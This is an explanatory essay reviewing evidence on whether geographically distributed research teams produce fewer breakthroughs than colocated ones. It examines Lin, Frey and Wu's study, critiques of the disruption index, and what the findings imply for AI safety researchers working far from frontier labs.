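# Does remote collaboration produce fewer breakthroughs? The evidence, and what it predicts for AI safety researchers far from the labs

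## What counts as distance and what counts as a breakthrough

Economists, sociologists and information scientists in a field called the science of science study how research gets done, mostly through large databases of papers, patents and citations. One open question in the field is how the locations of a team's members affect its work. Several studies report that distributed teams, whose members work in two or more places, make fewer breakthroughs than colocated teams, whose members all work in one place. If the studies are right, this matters to anyone deciding where to live or whom to fund, including in AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing harm), where some people work far from the companies whose systems they study.

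Teams have spread out. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022 preprint; final version in *Nature*, 2023) measured the distance between co-authors on 20 million papers. The average rose from under 100 km in 1960 to nearly 1,000 km in 2020. For inventors who shared a patent, it rose from about 250 km in 1976 to 750 km in 2020. Long-distance communication became almost free over the same decades, but the evidence suggests that this did not lead to a surge of new ideas.

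*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the output of new ideas divided by the number of researchers. Engineers have kept doubling the density of transistors on computer chips every two years or so, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort grew 23-fold over that period while the growth of economic productivity slowed by less than half, so most of the fall reflects extra researchers who did not speed up growth, rather than a collapse in discovery.

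*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported a related decline in how much the average paper or patent displaces earlier work, although the number of highly disruptive ones has held steady. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies of the trend, a large majority of which report a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 paper, so it is not an independent check. Wu, Wu and colleagues list remote collaboration among eleven candidate causes and regard none as definitive.

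### Why wider collaboration ought to help

The puzzle depends on the theory that new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties to get a better one. Economists call this recombination, and Weitzman modelled it in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA that needed both fine control of heating and cooling cycles and a way to isolate short fragments of DNA. The paper also measures how common combinations are among US patents, using the codes the Patent Office assigns to each patent for the technologies that make it new. It finds that 77 per cent of the patents granted between 1790 and 2010 carry at least two codes, and that roughly six in ten new patents introduce a combination that no earlier patent had.

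Wide collaboration should then have an advantage, because it gives researchers more combinations to try. A group that knows ten techniques can form 45 pairs of them. If it joins up with a distant group that knows ten others, they can form 190 pairs, including 100 that neither group could have tried alone because they combine one technique from each.

Some evidence suggests that papers are more likely to be highly cited when they add a few unusual combinations to familiar material. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) looked at which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, and compared each pairing with what chance would produce. Of the papers with a highly conventional core and a few odd pairings, 9.11 per cent were among the most-cited 5 per cent of papers. Only 5.33 per cent of papers with odd pairings but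 no such core were, barely above the base rate. Teams of three or more made odd pairings in 49.7 per cent of their papers, against 36.1 per cent for solo authors, so teams seem to help with recombination.

Weitzman's model also offers a way to resolve the puzzle. He argued that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate possible ideas than by our ability to develop them into usable form. Adding a partner 1,000 km away increases the number of possible combinations, but these may never have been scarce, and working with that partner may slow their development.

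Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot easily write down and that usually passes through contact. For example, an experienced experimenter may sense that one odd result out of ten deserves a second look without being able to give a rule for it. Codified knowledge, such as a dataset or a written protocol, can be emailed without loss. Lin and colleagues propose that the knowledge in a project is mostly tacit at first and becomes codified as the idea takes shape. If so, distance should do most harm at the beginning, when collaborators are still working out the idea, and rather little once the remaining work is a list of analyses to run.

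### Four kinds of distance

People use the word "remote" for at least four conditions, and they often quote evidence about one as if it settled another.

Lin and colleagues count a team as colocated if its members' institutions are in the same city. In their data, a scientist at the University of Pittsburgh who writes a paper with someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works at a distance of 916 km. If the co-author is instead at Carnegie Mellon University, also in Pittsburgh, the distance is 0 km. The data don't show whether the two ever met. Other studies count teammates as colocated only if they share an institution or a building.

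The rule works less well for patents because the patent database records where inventors live. Two engineers who share a workbench but live in neighbouring towns count as a distributed team. By this rule three quarters of patent teams are distributed, and 70 per cent of those have an average distance between members of 200 km or less. Some of these teams must have commuted to the same laboratory. The papers are therefore better evidence than the patents of what happens when teammates work apart.

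Working from home is different from working in a distributed team. An accountant who spends three days a week at her kitchen table, ten minutes from the office and all her colleagues, works remotely. Two physicists on different continents who each go into their department every morning form a distributed team, but neither works remotely. Members of distributed teams still discuss their ideas with people at their own institutions, according to a release from the Oxford Martin School, where Frey works. A home worker may have nobody to discuss them with. The kind of task matters too. Studies that find gains from home working concern routine and repetitive jobs, according to a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. Such jobs depend little on knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one person gets from another's knowledge without paying for it.

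Suppose four AI safety researchers share a room in Nairobi. Any study of team distance would count them as colocated, yet they are thousands of kilometres from San Francisco and London, where much of the leading work on AI is done. They miss the informal conversations there about which approach a rival group quietly dropped last month, or who is looking for a collaborator. This is distance from a leading cluster, and a finding that distributed teams do worse than colocated ones is not direct evidence of how it affects these four.

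Lack of access is a separate problem from distance, though the two can look alike. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. A researcher without permission to examine a lab's unreleased model can't study it any better from two streets away than from Nairobi. An astronomer without time on a large telescope has the same problem. Moving closer wouldn't solve it, but a contract granting access might.

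One person can be in all four situations at once, which is perhaps why people conflate them, but the remedies differ a good deal. A travel budget lets teammates spend a week in one room, but it does not give them access to a restricted model. Two people who cannot work out a half-formed idea over video will not be helped by an access agreement.

### Measuring a breakthrough

"Breakthrough" has no agreed definition, so each study has to pick something countable. The best-known results on distance use the disruption index, D for short, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. It needs nothing but citations. Take one paper, the focal paper, and sort later papers into three groups:

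- n_i is the number that cite the focal paper and none of the works on its reference list.
- n_j is the number that cite the focal paper and also at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and it runs from −1 to 1. The thought behind it is that a disruptive paper makes its own sources unnecessary. After James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix, authors who cited them had little reason to cite Linus Pauling's failed triple helix as well. A paper that consolidates a field has the opposite effect, and people go on citing it together with the work it built on.

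If 6 later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, 4 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 90 cite the references but not the paper, then D = (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 90) = 2/100 = 0.02. The 90 cannot change the sign of the score, but they pull it towards zero; without them it would be 0.2. The sign depends on very few citations here. If one of the 6 had also cited one of the references, the counts would be 5 and 5 and D would be 0.

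That fragility matters because many studies do not compare average scores. They compare the disruption probability, the share of papers or patents that score above some threshold, and the shortfall of distributed teams on this measure is the distance penalty. Lin and colleagues, who do find a penalty, set their threshold at zero. Our paper with its 0.02 therefore counts as disruptive in exactly the same way as the Watson and Crick paper, to which they give 0.96. (Park and colleagues give that same paper 0.62. They used a different database and counted only the first five years of citations, so scores from different studies do not compare directly.)

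Researchers disagree about what a high disruption score means. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the index captures relative innovation, meaning whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the index relies on the strong assumption that a citation always signals a flow of knowledge, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure outright.

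The alternatives also have problems. Citation counts measure how much other researchers use a paper, regardless of whether it displaces earlier work or builds on it. Park and colleagues compare Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix with a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, who used established theorems to build a method for calculating the structure of electrons. Each paper received over a hundred citations within five years, and each is tied to a Nobel prize, but Watson and Crick's scores 0.62 for disruption and Kohn and Sham's scores −0.22. In Lin and colleagues' data, citations rise with the distance between authors while disruption falls. The same teams could therefore look successful to someone who cares about influence and unsuccessful to someone who cares about displacing earlier work.

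Prizes reflect expert judgement, unlike formulas, but they are too rare to help much in judging ordinary teams, and the wait between a discovery and its Nobel prize has been growing. Prizes and the index can also disagree completely, as they do for Kohn and Sham. The index can conflict with common sense too, since it gives the 2001 paper on the human genome sequence a score of −0.017, in the bottom 6 per cent.

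Another way to identify breakthroughs is to look for new terms, on the theory that a radical idea usually needs a new name. Lin and colleagues checked which papers introduced a scientific concept, such as "time-evolving block decimation", and which patents introduced a new technology code. This method doesn't depend on what later authors cite. But only 0.37 per cent of papers introduce a concept by this test, and people can also give an old idea a new name.

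### Why a plain comparison can mislead

Even with a perfect measure of breakthroughs, we could not safely blame distance for a gap between colocated and distributed teams, because the people and projects in the two groups differ to begin with. Statisticians call this problem selection. For example, two researchers, Ana and Bruno, might each have 100 papers. Ana's papers are disruptive 30 per cent of the time and Bruno's 10 per cent, and distance makes no difference to either rate. But Ana works mostly with people down the corridor, and Bruno mostly with people abroad.

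| | Colocated papers | Of which disruptive | Distributed papers | Of which disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Bruno | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Together | 100 | 26 | 100 | 14 |

The pooled figures show 26 per cent against 14, a gap of 12 points that distance did nothing to cause.

Real teams differ in this way. In Lin and colleagues' data, members of distributed teams had been publishing for an average of 11.8 years, compared with 9.6 for members of colocated teams. Distributed teams had also grown larger, to 5.2 members compared with 4.3, and earlier research had linked large teams to less disruptive work. Researchers can adjust for team size and career length because the database records them, but it has no measure of talent.

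Fixed effects deal with part of that by comparing a person or team only with itself at other times, so whatever stays constant about them drops out. In the table, this means comparing Ana's 30 per cent in colocated teams with her 30 per cent in distributed ones, and doing the same for Bruno, which correctly shows no effect. When Lin and colleagues applied fixed effects to authors, the penalty shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that less disruptive scholars may end up at more marginal universities, where they have more to gain from distant partners.

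People who have only worked in one kind of team contribute nothing to this comparison. The method also doesn't account for people choosing which projects to do with whom, which seems to me the most serious gap in this literature. If Ana keeps her half-formed hunches for the colleague next door and sends well-defined analyses to her partners abroad, her distributed papers will be less disruptive than her colocated ones, and fixed effects will show a penalty for distance. Moving those partners into her building would not remove the penalty if she still gave them the same analyses.

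Comparing the same team before and after its members separate comes closer to isolating the effect of distance. The VoxEU column describes such a comparison over 60 years. A team had on average about a 10 per cent chance of producing disruptive research, and that chance fell by around 2 percentage points, or a fifth, when the team split up geographically. But a member who leaves for a bigger job may also have less time for old collaborators, and the comparison would then count the effect of the job as an effect of distance.

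A natural experiment gets around this problem by using an outside event that changes the distance between researchers for reasons unrelated to their work. For example, an airline might open a direct route between two cities, or a building fault might scatter the tenants across town. Because the researchers didn't choose the new distance to suit their project, a change in what they produce is easier to attribute to distance. However, the event may have changed other things too. The pandemic sent researchers home, but it also closed laboratories and schools.

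In a randomised trial, the experimenter randomly assigns people to work together in person or apart. With enough participants, the two groups resemble each other on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure, which no other design offers. These trials are less realistic, though. An experimenter can easily assign strangers to an hour of brainstorming by video, but few scientists would agree to be randomly assigned a place to work for the next five years. The good ideas a group has in an hour are also very different from a paper that makes its own references obsolete.

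## The largest comparison of colocated and distributed teams

Lin and colleagues relied on a large sample and adjusted statistically for differences between the people in colocated and distributed teams. They ran no experiment and had no outside event to use as a natural one. The main figures in their preprint match those in the manuscript in Oxford's repository.

The study started with 87 million journal articles in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, and left out conference papers because citation habits there may differ. Removing single-author articles left 58 million. About 36 million of those lacked an affiliation for at least one author, and another 2 million had an author with more than one affiliation. Removing both groups left 20 million articles by 22.6 million scientists in 3,562 cities. Excluding authors with more than one affiliation drops papers by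 people who hold posts in two cities, who may travel most between their teams. The patent data cover about 4 million US patents by 2.7 million inventors.

Colocated (same-city) teams wrote 68 per cent of the papers. Members were an average of 200 km or less apart in 22 per cent of the distributed teams, and more than 600 km apart in 60 per cent. Two people checked 131 links between authors and places by hand and found one mistake, so wrong locations are unlikely to have affected the results much.

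### The raw gap

Of the papers by colocated teams, 28 per cent score above zero on the disruption index. For teams whose members are on average more than 600 km apart, the figure is 22 per cent. The disruption probability of patents falls from 67 to 55 per cent over the same range. In relative terms both falls are about a fifth. (Zero is also a low bar for a breakthrough if two thirds of colocated patents clear it.)

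A news article in the magazine *Physics*, *Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face*, misreports these results as drops of 6 and 12 per cent in the disruption score. The drops were 6 and 12 percentage points in the share of works that score above zero, which does not measure how far the typical score fell.

Distance makes it harder to meet, and it can also leave people with few working hours in common. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues split the distributed teams by whether they spanned more than one time zone. For papers, the disruption probability is 28 per cent for colocated teams, 24 per cent for distributed teams within one time zone and 22 per cent for teams that span several. For patents, the figures are 67, 61 and 55 per cent. Awkward meeting times can't explain the whole gap between colocated teams and those spanning several time zones,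 because two thirds of it in papers and half of it in patents appears among distributed teams within one time zone.

Whitfield, in *Researchers might need to be near their collaborators to break new ground*, points out that the fall is especially steep at short distances, and reads this as a sign that physical presence matters. That may be right, but we would see the same pattern if what mattered was whether people worked with their own department or with outsiders. A partner 50 km away is already an outsider, and another 500 km would hardly change that.

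The gap appears across the fields, periods and team sizes that Lin and colleagues plot. It also remains under other measures of distance, such as the chance that two randomly chosen team members are in the same place. That measure distinguishes a team with four people in Pittsburgh and one in Boston from a team of five people in five cities, while the basic comparison puts both in the same category.

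Distributed teams also introduce new scientific concepts less often, a measure that doesn't use later citations. They do so in 0.32 per cent of their papers, against 0.40 per cent for colocated teams. That is a relative fall of a fifth, much like the fall in disruption. The difference almost disappears for patents, where 3.22 per cent of those from distributed teams introduce a new technology code, against 3.33 per cent of those from colocated teams. Lin and colleagues report these shares only without controls. Their controls remove most of the gap in disruption, and might shrink the gap in new concepts as well.

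Citations to both papers and patents in their first five years rise with the distance between team members, but this is another raw comparison. Distributed teams have more members, each with colleagues who may cite the work.

### How much of the gap survives the controls

Lin and colleagues fitted a series of linear regressions, adding controls at each step. The table gives the difference in disruption probability between distributed and colocated teams in each regression, so a coefficient of −0.0484 means distributed teams are 4.84 percentage points less likely to have a disruption score above zero.

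| Control added | Papers | Patents | Observations (papers; patents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0484 | −0.0746 | 13.7m; 2.9m |
| Team size | −0.0380 | −0.0706 | 13.7m; 2.9m |
| Before or after 2000 | −0.0262 | −0.0758 | 13.7m; 2.9m |
| Field | −0.0259 | −0.0580 | 13.7m; 2.9m |
| Author fixed effects | −0.0146 | −0.0050 | 45.1m; 9.0m |
| Career age, mix of disciplines, weak ties | −0.0086 | −0.0080 | 13.6m; 3.8m |

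By the last row, the raw gap has shrunk by 82 per cent for papers and 89 per cent for patents. For papers, team size, date and author fixed effects each reduce the gap by about one point. For patents, almost all of the reduction comes from comparing each inventor's patents only with that inventor's other patents. This suggests that inventors who often work in distributed teams file less disruptive patents even when they work with people nearby.

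Lin and colleagues also express the adjusted result as probabilities. When a team goes from one city to an average distance of more than 600 km, its predicted chance of a disruptive paper falls from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent, and of a disruptive patent from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent. The relative falls are 4.4 and 2.9 per cent. Put another way, colocated teams would produce 204 disruptive papers in every 1,000 and distant ones 195. (The fall for patents is about twice the coefficient in the table, presumably because the coefficient covers all distributed teams, and most of the inventors in those live within 200 km of each other.)

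Harry Collins, a social scientist at Cardiff University, told Science Media Centre Spain that even the raw gap of 28 against 22 per cent was "embarrassingly small" and no basis for action. The adjusted gap is about a seventh of that. A scientist who wrote 100 papers, all with distant partners, would have about one fewer disruptive paper than if she had written them all with people in her own city. That difference is too small to guide her choice of where to live, but a funding agency that pays for 100,000 papers might care about getting 900 fewer disruptive ones. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared teams before and after they split up and found a larger loss of around 2 points.

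Some of the differences between rows in the table probably come from changes in the sample, not from the added controls. In the first four rows, each observation is a paper. From the fifth row on, it is one author on one paper, so a paper with ten authors counts ten times. The last row drops more than two thirds of those records, partly because Lin and colleagues could identify a person's home discipline only if that person had at least three papers, more than half of them in one field. This rule excludes many beginners and generalists. The patent penalty grows in this last step, from 0.50 to 0.80 points.

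### What the controls leave out

The remaining gap in papers is too large to plausibly be due to chance. With 13.6 million observations, the standard error on the 0.86-point estimate is only 0.03 points. Bias is a bigger worry, because in a sample this large, even a small difference between the two groups that the controls missed could produce a statistically significant gap.

The control for time looks weakest. The model includes only whether a paper appeared before or after 2000, so papers from 1961 and 1999 get the same value. Between those years, teams spread out and disruption scores fell. The distributed papers in the early period will therefore tend to be the later ones, which would have scored lower anyway. This could matter a good deal, since appearing after 2000 lowers a paper's disruption probability by 7.6 points, about nine times the estimate for distance. Controlling for the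 team's average career age probably removes some of this drift, because career age rises with each calendar year. Controlling for each publication year separately would have removed the drift more directly.

Lin and colleagues also don't control for the length of a paper's reference list. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, find that longer lists mechanically lower the index, and that larger teams are more disruptive than smaller ones once they equalise list length. In Lin and colleagues' last model, each extra team member lowers the disruption probability by 1.5 points, more than spreading the team over two cities does. If differences in list length can reverse the team-size effect, they might also explain some or all of the smaller distance effect. That depends on whether distributed teams cite more works than colocated teams of the same size,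 which Lin and colleagues don't report.

Another problem works in the opposite direction. The last model holds constant two benefits that recombination theory led us to expect from distant partners, so its distance estimate leaves them out. Distributed teams mix disciplines more often than colocated ones (35.6 per cent of teams against 28.9) and more often contain a weak tie, meaning two co-authors who share relatively few of their other collaborators (94.4 per cent against 82.1). In the model, mixing disciplines raises the disruption probability by 1.1 points and having a weak tie raises it by 0.6. Multiplying each effect by how much more common the feature is in distributed teams gives a total of about 0.14 points, or a sixth of the penalty. Distant partners do seem to bring useful variety, but too little to offset the penalty.

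Another model lets the penalty differ before and after 2000. For papers, it falls from 1.27 points to 0.78. For patents, it appears to rise from 0.56 to 0.88. The preprint marks this rise as highly significant, but an estimate of 0.32 points with a standard error of 0.18 would not normally be significant even at the 5 per cent level.

### Who comes up with the idea

Lin and colleagues also examined the statements in which authors declare who did what, because citation data can't explain why distributed teams would do worse. They collected 89,575 statements from papers published between 2003 and 2020, about two thirds from *PLOS ONE* and the rest from *PNAS*, *Nature* and *Science*. They used software to sort the contributions into four activities, and identified 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team. The table shows how often these same people took part in each activity.

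| Activity | In colocated teams | In distributed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

In a distributed team, the same person mostly takes on fewer jobs. Lin and colleagues describe the change as a move from conceptual to technical work, but the figures only partly fit that description. Data analysis, which they class as technical, falls by 8 points, and performing experiments rises by just one.

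Members of distributed teams are less likely to help conceive the research partly because their teams are larger. As a team grows from two members to ten, the share who do so falls from about 90 to 40 per cent. With author fixed effects and controls for team size, field and whether the paper appeared before or after 2010, the drop for distributed teams is 5.4 percentage points instead of 12. With the same controls, their members are 1.6 points more likely to perform experiments.

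To see whether the pattern holds beyond four journals, Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on the contribution statements and used it to guess the roles of authors on 16.4 million papers. It classed 48 per cent of members of colocated teams as conceptual workers, compared with 42 per cent in distributed teams. But the network's eight inputs include whether someone is first author or corresponding author. Large teams have few such positions per member, so the result may again partly reflect team size.

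Lin and colleagues also found 15,294 pairs of scientists who had written papers together in both colocated and distributed teams. These pairs are better evidence because comparing the same people rules out the explanation that distributed teams simply attract less imaginative ones. Both members helped conceive the research in 33.5 per cent of cases when the team was colocated and 28.3 per cent when it was distributed. Comparing each pair only with itself, with the same kinds of control, reduces the difference to 1.96 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.47. Among 2,343 groups of three or more, the raw figure was 21.6 per cent in colocated teams and 17.8 per cent in distributed ones.

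Wu told Physics that someone who moves away goes from being the "brains" of a project to being the "muscle", but the pair comparison does not quite establish this. Lin and colleagues describe it as following collaborators before and after someone moved, but they define colocated and distributed by the whole team. Two people who never left Pittsburgh would therefore qualify if they once wrote a paper by themselves and later wrote another with a third author in Boston. The comparison also does not show which member of a separated pair stopped contributing ideas, so it could be the one who stayed behind.

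### Senior and junior co-authors

Lin and colleagues also examined whether two co-authors are less likely to conceive research together when one is more established, as measured by total citations at the time. In colocated teams, two authors do so about 34 per cent of the time, however far apart their citation counts are. In distributed teams, the figure is 33 per cent for two authors with equal counts, but it falls to 23 per cent when one has 10,000 times as many citations as the other, such as an eminent professor with 30,000 and a newcomer with three.

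Erin Leahey, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on declining disruption, calls this finding "powerful and timely" in Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research*. In the University of Oxford press release *Remote collaborations deliver fewer scientific breakthroughs*, Wu's explanation is that being in the same place weakens hierarchy. A graduate student can raise a half-formed thought with a senior professor more easily in a hallway than in an email.

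Another explanation is that unequal pairs in colocated and distributed teams have different working relationships. Many of the pairs in one city will be students and their own supervisors, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Supervisors are supposed to develop ideas with their students. An unequal pair in two cities is more likely to be an eminent scientist and a junior member of someone else's laboratory, who might not conceive research together even if they worked on the same floor.

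Peers in different cities work out new ideas together almost as often as peers in the same city, 33 per cent of the time against 34. If tacit knowledge is hard to share at a distance, we would expect a larger gap. These figures are unadjusted, and peers who write together at a distance may have met years earlier. But on their face they suggest that distance mainly affects who gets a say in the idea, and that two people on an equal footing can manage quite well without working in the same place.

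### Does distance harm ideas, or do people recruit distant partners for other work?

Suppose that Mei, a biologist in Pittsburgh, designs an experiment with a colleague down the hall. The experiment needs a rare microscope, so they write to Kenji, who runs one in Kyoto. He takes the images and becomes an author, and the contribution statement lists him under performing experiments. The paper would not exist without him, but he had no part in the idea because it was complete before he heard of it, not because he was far away.

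Suppose instead that Mei and Kenji once shared an office and had begun to form an idea for a project. After he moved to Kyoto, they exchanged a few emails about it and then dropped it. They still write papers together, but now she designs the experiments and he takes the images. This time they lost an idea because of the distance. The contribution statements on their papers would look the same in both cases, and a database of published papers wouldn't include the one they never wrote.

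Comparing the same scientist or the same pair in both settings does not settle whether distance itself makes work less disruptive, because people can choose different projects for different settings. It also isn't obvious that a paper is worse when fewer people conceive it, since an idea one person had alone may be as original as one that five people worked out together. Lin and colleagues' explanation requires both that distance keeps people out of conceiving the work and that their absence makes the work less disruptive, but the contribution statements are evidence only about the first claim.

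Lin and colleagues could test the second step with their own data. If joint conception is what matters, distributed papers that most of the authors conceived together should be about as disruptive as colocated papers conceived the same way. If they were less disruptive, something else would have to explain the difference. Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Lin and colleagues recommend that managers give projects aimed at disruptive innovation to colocated teams, and that governments cut the cost of travel and make housing affordable where knowledge industries cluster. Roberta Sinatra, a computational social scientist at the University of Copenhagen, told Physics that funders' encouragement of collaboration across institutions and countries is "not necessarily a good idea" in light of the study. This advice is sensible if distance suppresses ideas. But if people mostly recruit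 distant partners for their instruments and skills, discouraging such partnerships would deprive Mei of a microscope without changing her idea.

Some researchers think meeting in person is vital for reasons unrelated to the disruption index. Jürgen Renn, a director at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, told Science Media Centre Spain that exploring new ideas takes spontaneity and trust that only develops in close proximity. Collins, who has doubts about the index, agrees that scientists need to meet but doesn't think they need to live near each other. His example is the search for gravitational waves, which involved about 1,250 scientists around the world and led to a Nobel prize. They met a few times a year in different places, which he thinks was enough to pass on their tacit knowledge. Lin and colleagues' data don't distinguish a team like this from one whose members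 have never met.

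## Whether the disruption index can carry the conclusion

Lin and colleagues call a paper disruptive if its disruption index is above zero, which depends partly on how many works the paper cites. If distributed teams cite more works, their papers will look less disruptive even when their ideas are just as original. Critics have shown that the number of references distorts other results based on the index, including a famous one about team size, so the distance penalty should be checked for the same problem.

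### How one more reference changes the score

Take again the paper that 6 later papers cite without any of its references and 4 cite along with at least one of them, while 90 cite only the references. Its score is 0.02. Now suppose that its author had added one more reference, to a popular software package. Another 100 papers cite the package but not the focal paper, so n_k rises from 90 to 190. Two of the 6 papers also happen to cite the package, which moves them from n_i to n_j. The score becomes

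D = (4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 190) = −2/200 = −0.01

The paper has stopped counting as disruptive, though its content hasn't changed and the same ten papers cite it.

The extra reference diluted the score by adding 100 papers to n_k, but that alone would only have lowered it to 2/200, or 0.01. The score turned negative because two papers also changed groups. Lin and colleagues use only the sign of the score, so dilution can't affect their result, but regrouping can.

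A few extra references can turn a paper's disruption score from positive to negative. Suppose that each later paper citing a focal paper has a 6 per cent chance of citing any given reference in the focal paper's list, independently of the others. The chance that it cites none of them is then 54 per cent if the list has 10 references, 48 per cent if it has 12 and 29 per cent if it has 20. A typical paper's score would turn negative between 11 and 12 references, where that chance falls below half. The 6 per cent figure is invented, but Huang and Xie found a similar pattern in 47 million papers. In their data, the average score turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at around 30 and then levels off just below zero.

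Huang and Xie also shuffled the citations in their database while keeping the number that each paper made and received almost the same. The shuffled network contains no information about whose ideas displaced whose, but the average score still fell as reference lists got longer, by about 85 per cent as much as in the real network. This is only a limited problem for Lin and colleagues, because hardly any paper in the shuffled network cites both a work and one of that work's references. The fall therefore came from dilution, and the average never went below zero.

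### Papers with no recorded references

A missing reference list distorts the score far more than a long one. If the database has lost the references of our example paper, no later paper can count as citing them, so n_j and n_k are both zero. All ten papers that cite the example count toward n_i, so D = 10/10 = 1, the maximum, and a single citing paper would give the same score.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the reported decline in disruption in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the published charts, although the calculations included them. They could not see the reference lists in the database behind those charts, so they used an open one, SciSciNet, where 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers scored exactly 1. Of those,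 97 per cent had no recorded references. They opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work.

Records with empty reference lists score 1 on the index. They become rarer as databases improve, which alone lowers average disruption. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents scoring 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents. In a regression on the SciSciNet papers, adding a yes-or-no variable for an empty reference list raised the share of variation explained from 15 to 95 per cent.

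Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the problem is SciSciNet. About a fifth of the records they could match to other databases were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues opened, 48 also appear in the Web of Science, the database behind the original result, which records references for 45 of them. Some real breakthroughs, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, do cite nothing. When Park and colleagues exclude papers with empty reference lists, they still find that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

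This reply is a better defence of the decline than of the distance result. SciSciNet derives from the Microsoft Academic Graph, the database Lin and colleagues used. They required every author to have an affiliation, which will have removed the children's books and probably many of the faulty records, though perhaps not all of them. Since only 28 per cent of colocated papers score above zero, even a modest number of empty reference lists could matter. The error would also make colocated teams look more disruptive, because reference lists are missing more often from older papers, and teams used to be closer together.

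### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that disruption scores would fall over time even with perfect citation records. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Researchers also publish more papers each year, and together these trends increase the total number of citations by about 5 per cent a year, which Petersen and colleagues call citation inflation.

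One study simulated the growth of a scientific literature to test whether longer reference lists lower the disruption score. In one version, the lists kept growing, and the average score fell much as it does in real data. In the other, the lists stopped growing at 34 references partway through, and the score stopped falling and began to rise.

They also used a natural experiment. From 2011 the journal *PNAS* let authors choose a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Articles in the two formats had similar numbers of authors and citations, but PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in the standard format. PNAS Plus articles also had scores closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference in scores. Because authors chose the format, the comparison isn't randomized. It also measured only how far scores were from zero, ignoring their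 sign, so it is evidence of dilution but not of the regrouping that could affect Lin and colleagues' results.

Petersen and colleagues suspect that anything that increases over time, such as the distance between co-authors, will appear to reduce disruption. They criticise Lin and colleagues for leaving out reference and citation counts and controlling only crudely for time. They also object to contrasting the double helix paper's high score with the human genome paper's low one. The first had 2 authors and 6 references, while the second had more than 200 authors and 452 references, so the scores might differ a lot even if the papers were equally original.

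Petersen and colleagues accept that using only the sign of the index avoids dilution, but say the sign can still be distorted by missing data and by changes in how people cite, especially self-citation. If a team publishes a paper that cites its own earlier work, and its members later cite both, each of those later papers counts toward n_j and lowers the score. Larger teams have more people who can do this, and distributed teams are larger on average.

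### The dispute over team size

The best test of how much the length of a paper's reference list matters comes from research on team size. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, who later co-wrote the distance study, reported with Dashun Wang and James Evans that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop existing ideas. Researchers have since re-examined this result, accounting for reference counts, and they disagree about how much of the effect remains.

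Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles published between 1995 and 2015. When they controlled for reference and citation counts, disruption rose slightly with team size among teams of three or more. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attribute the critics' positive effect of team size to the five-year citation window. They argue that papers by small teams take longer to gain recognition, so counting only five years of citations understates how disruptive they are. Using the critics' model, with its controls for reference and citation counts, they reproduced the positive effect at five years and found that it turned negative with windows of about ten years or more. For 676,831 papers from 2005, extending the window from five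 years to twenty alone reversed the result. They also note that the 2019 study had repeated its analysis without self-citations and found the same pattern.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* shows how much such choices matter. It uses 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, and includes only papers whose references are all in the database. Across 320 models, each with a different combination of plausible choices, larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 and significantly more disruptive in 38. The analysis then kept only the 60 models that did not use five-year windows and that included both author fixed effects and a control for citations. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of them.

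The effect is tiny, though. On average across those 60 models, going from two authors to seven lowers the score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. By comparison, the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile is about 30 per cent of a standard deviation.

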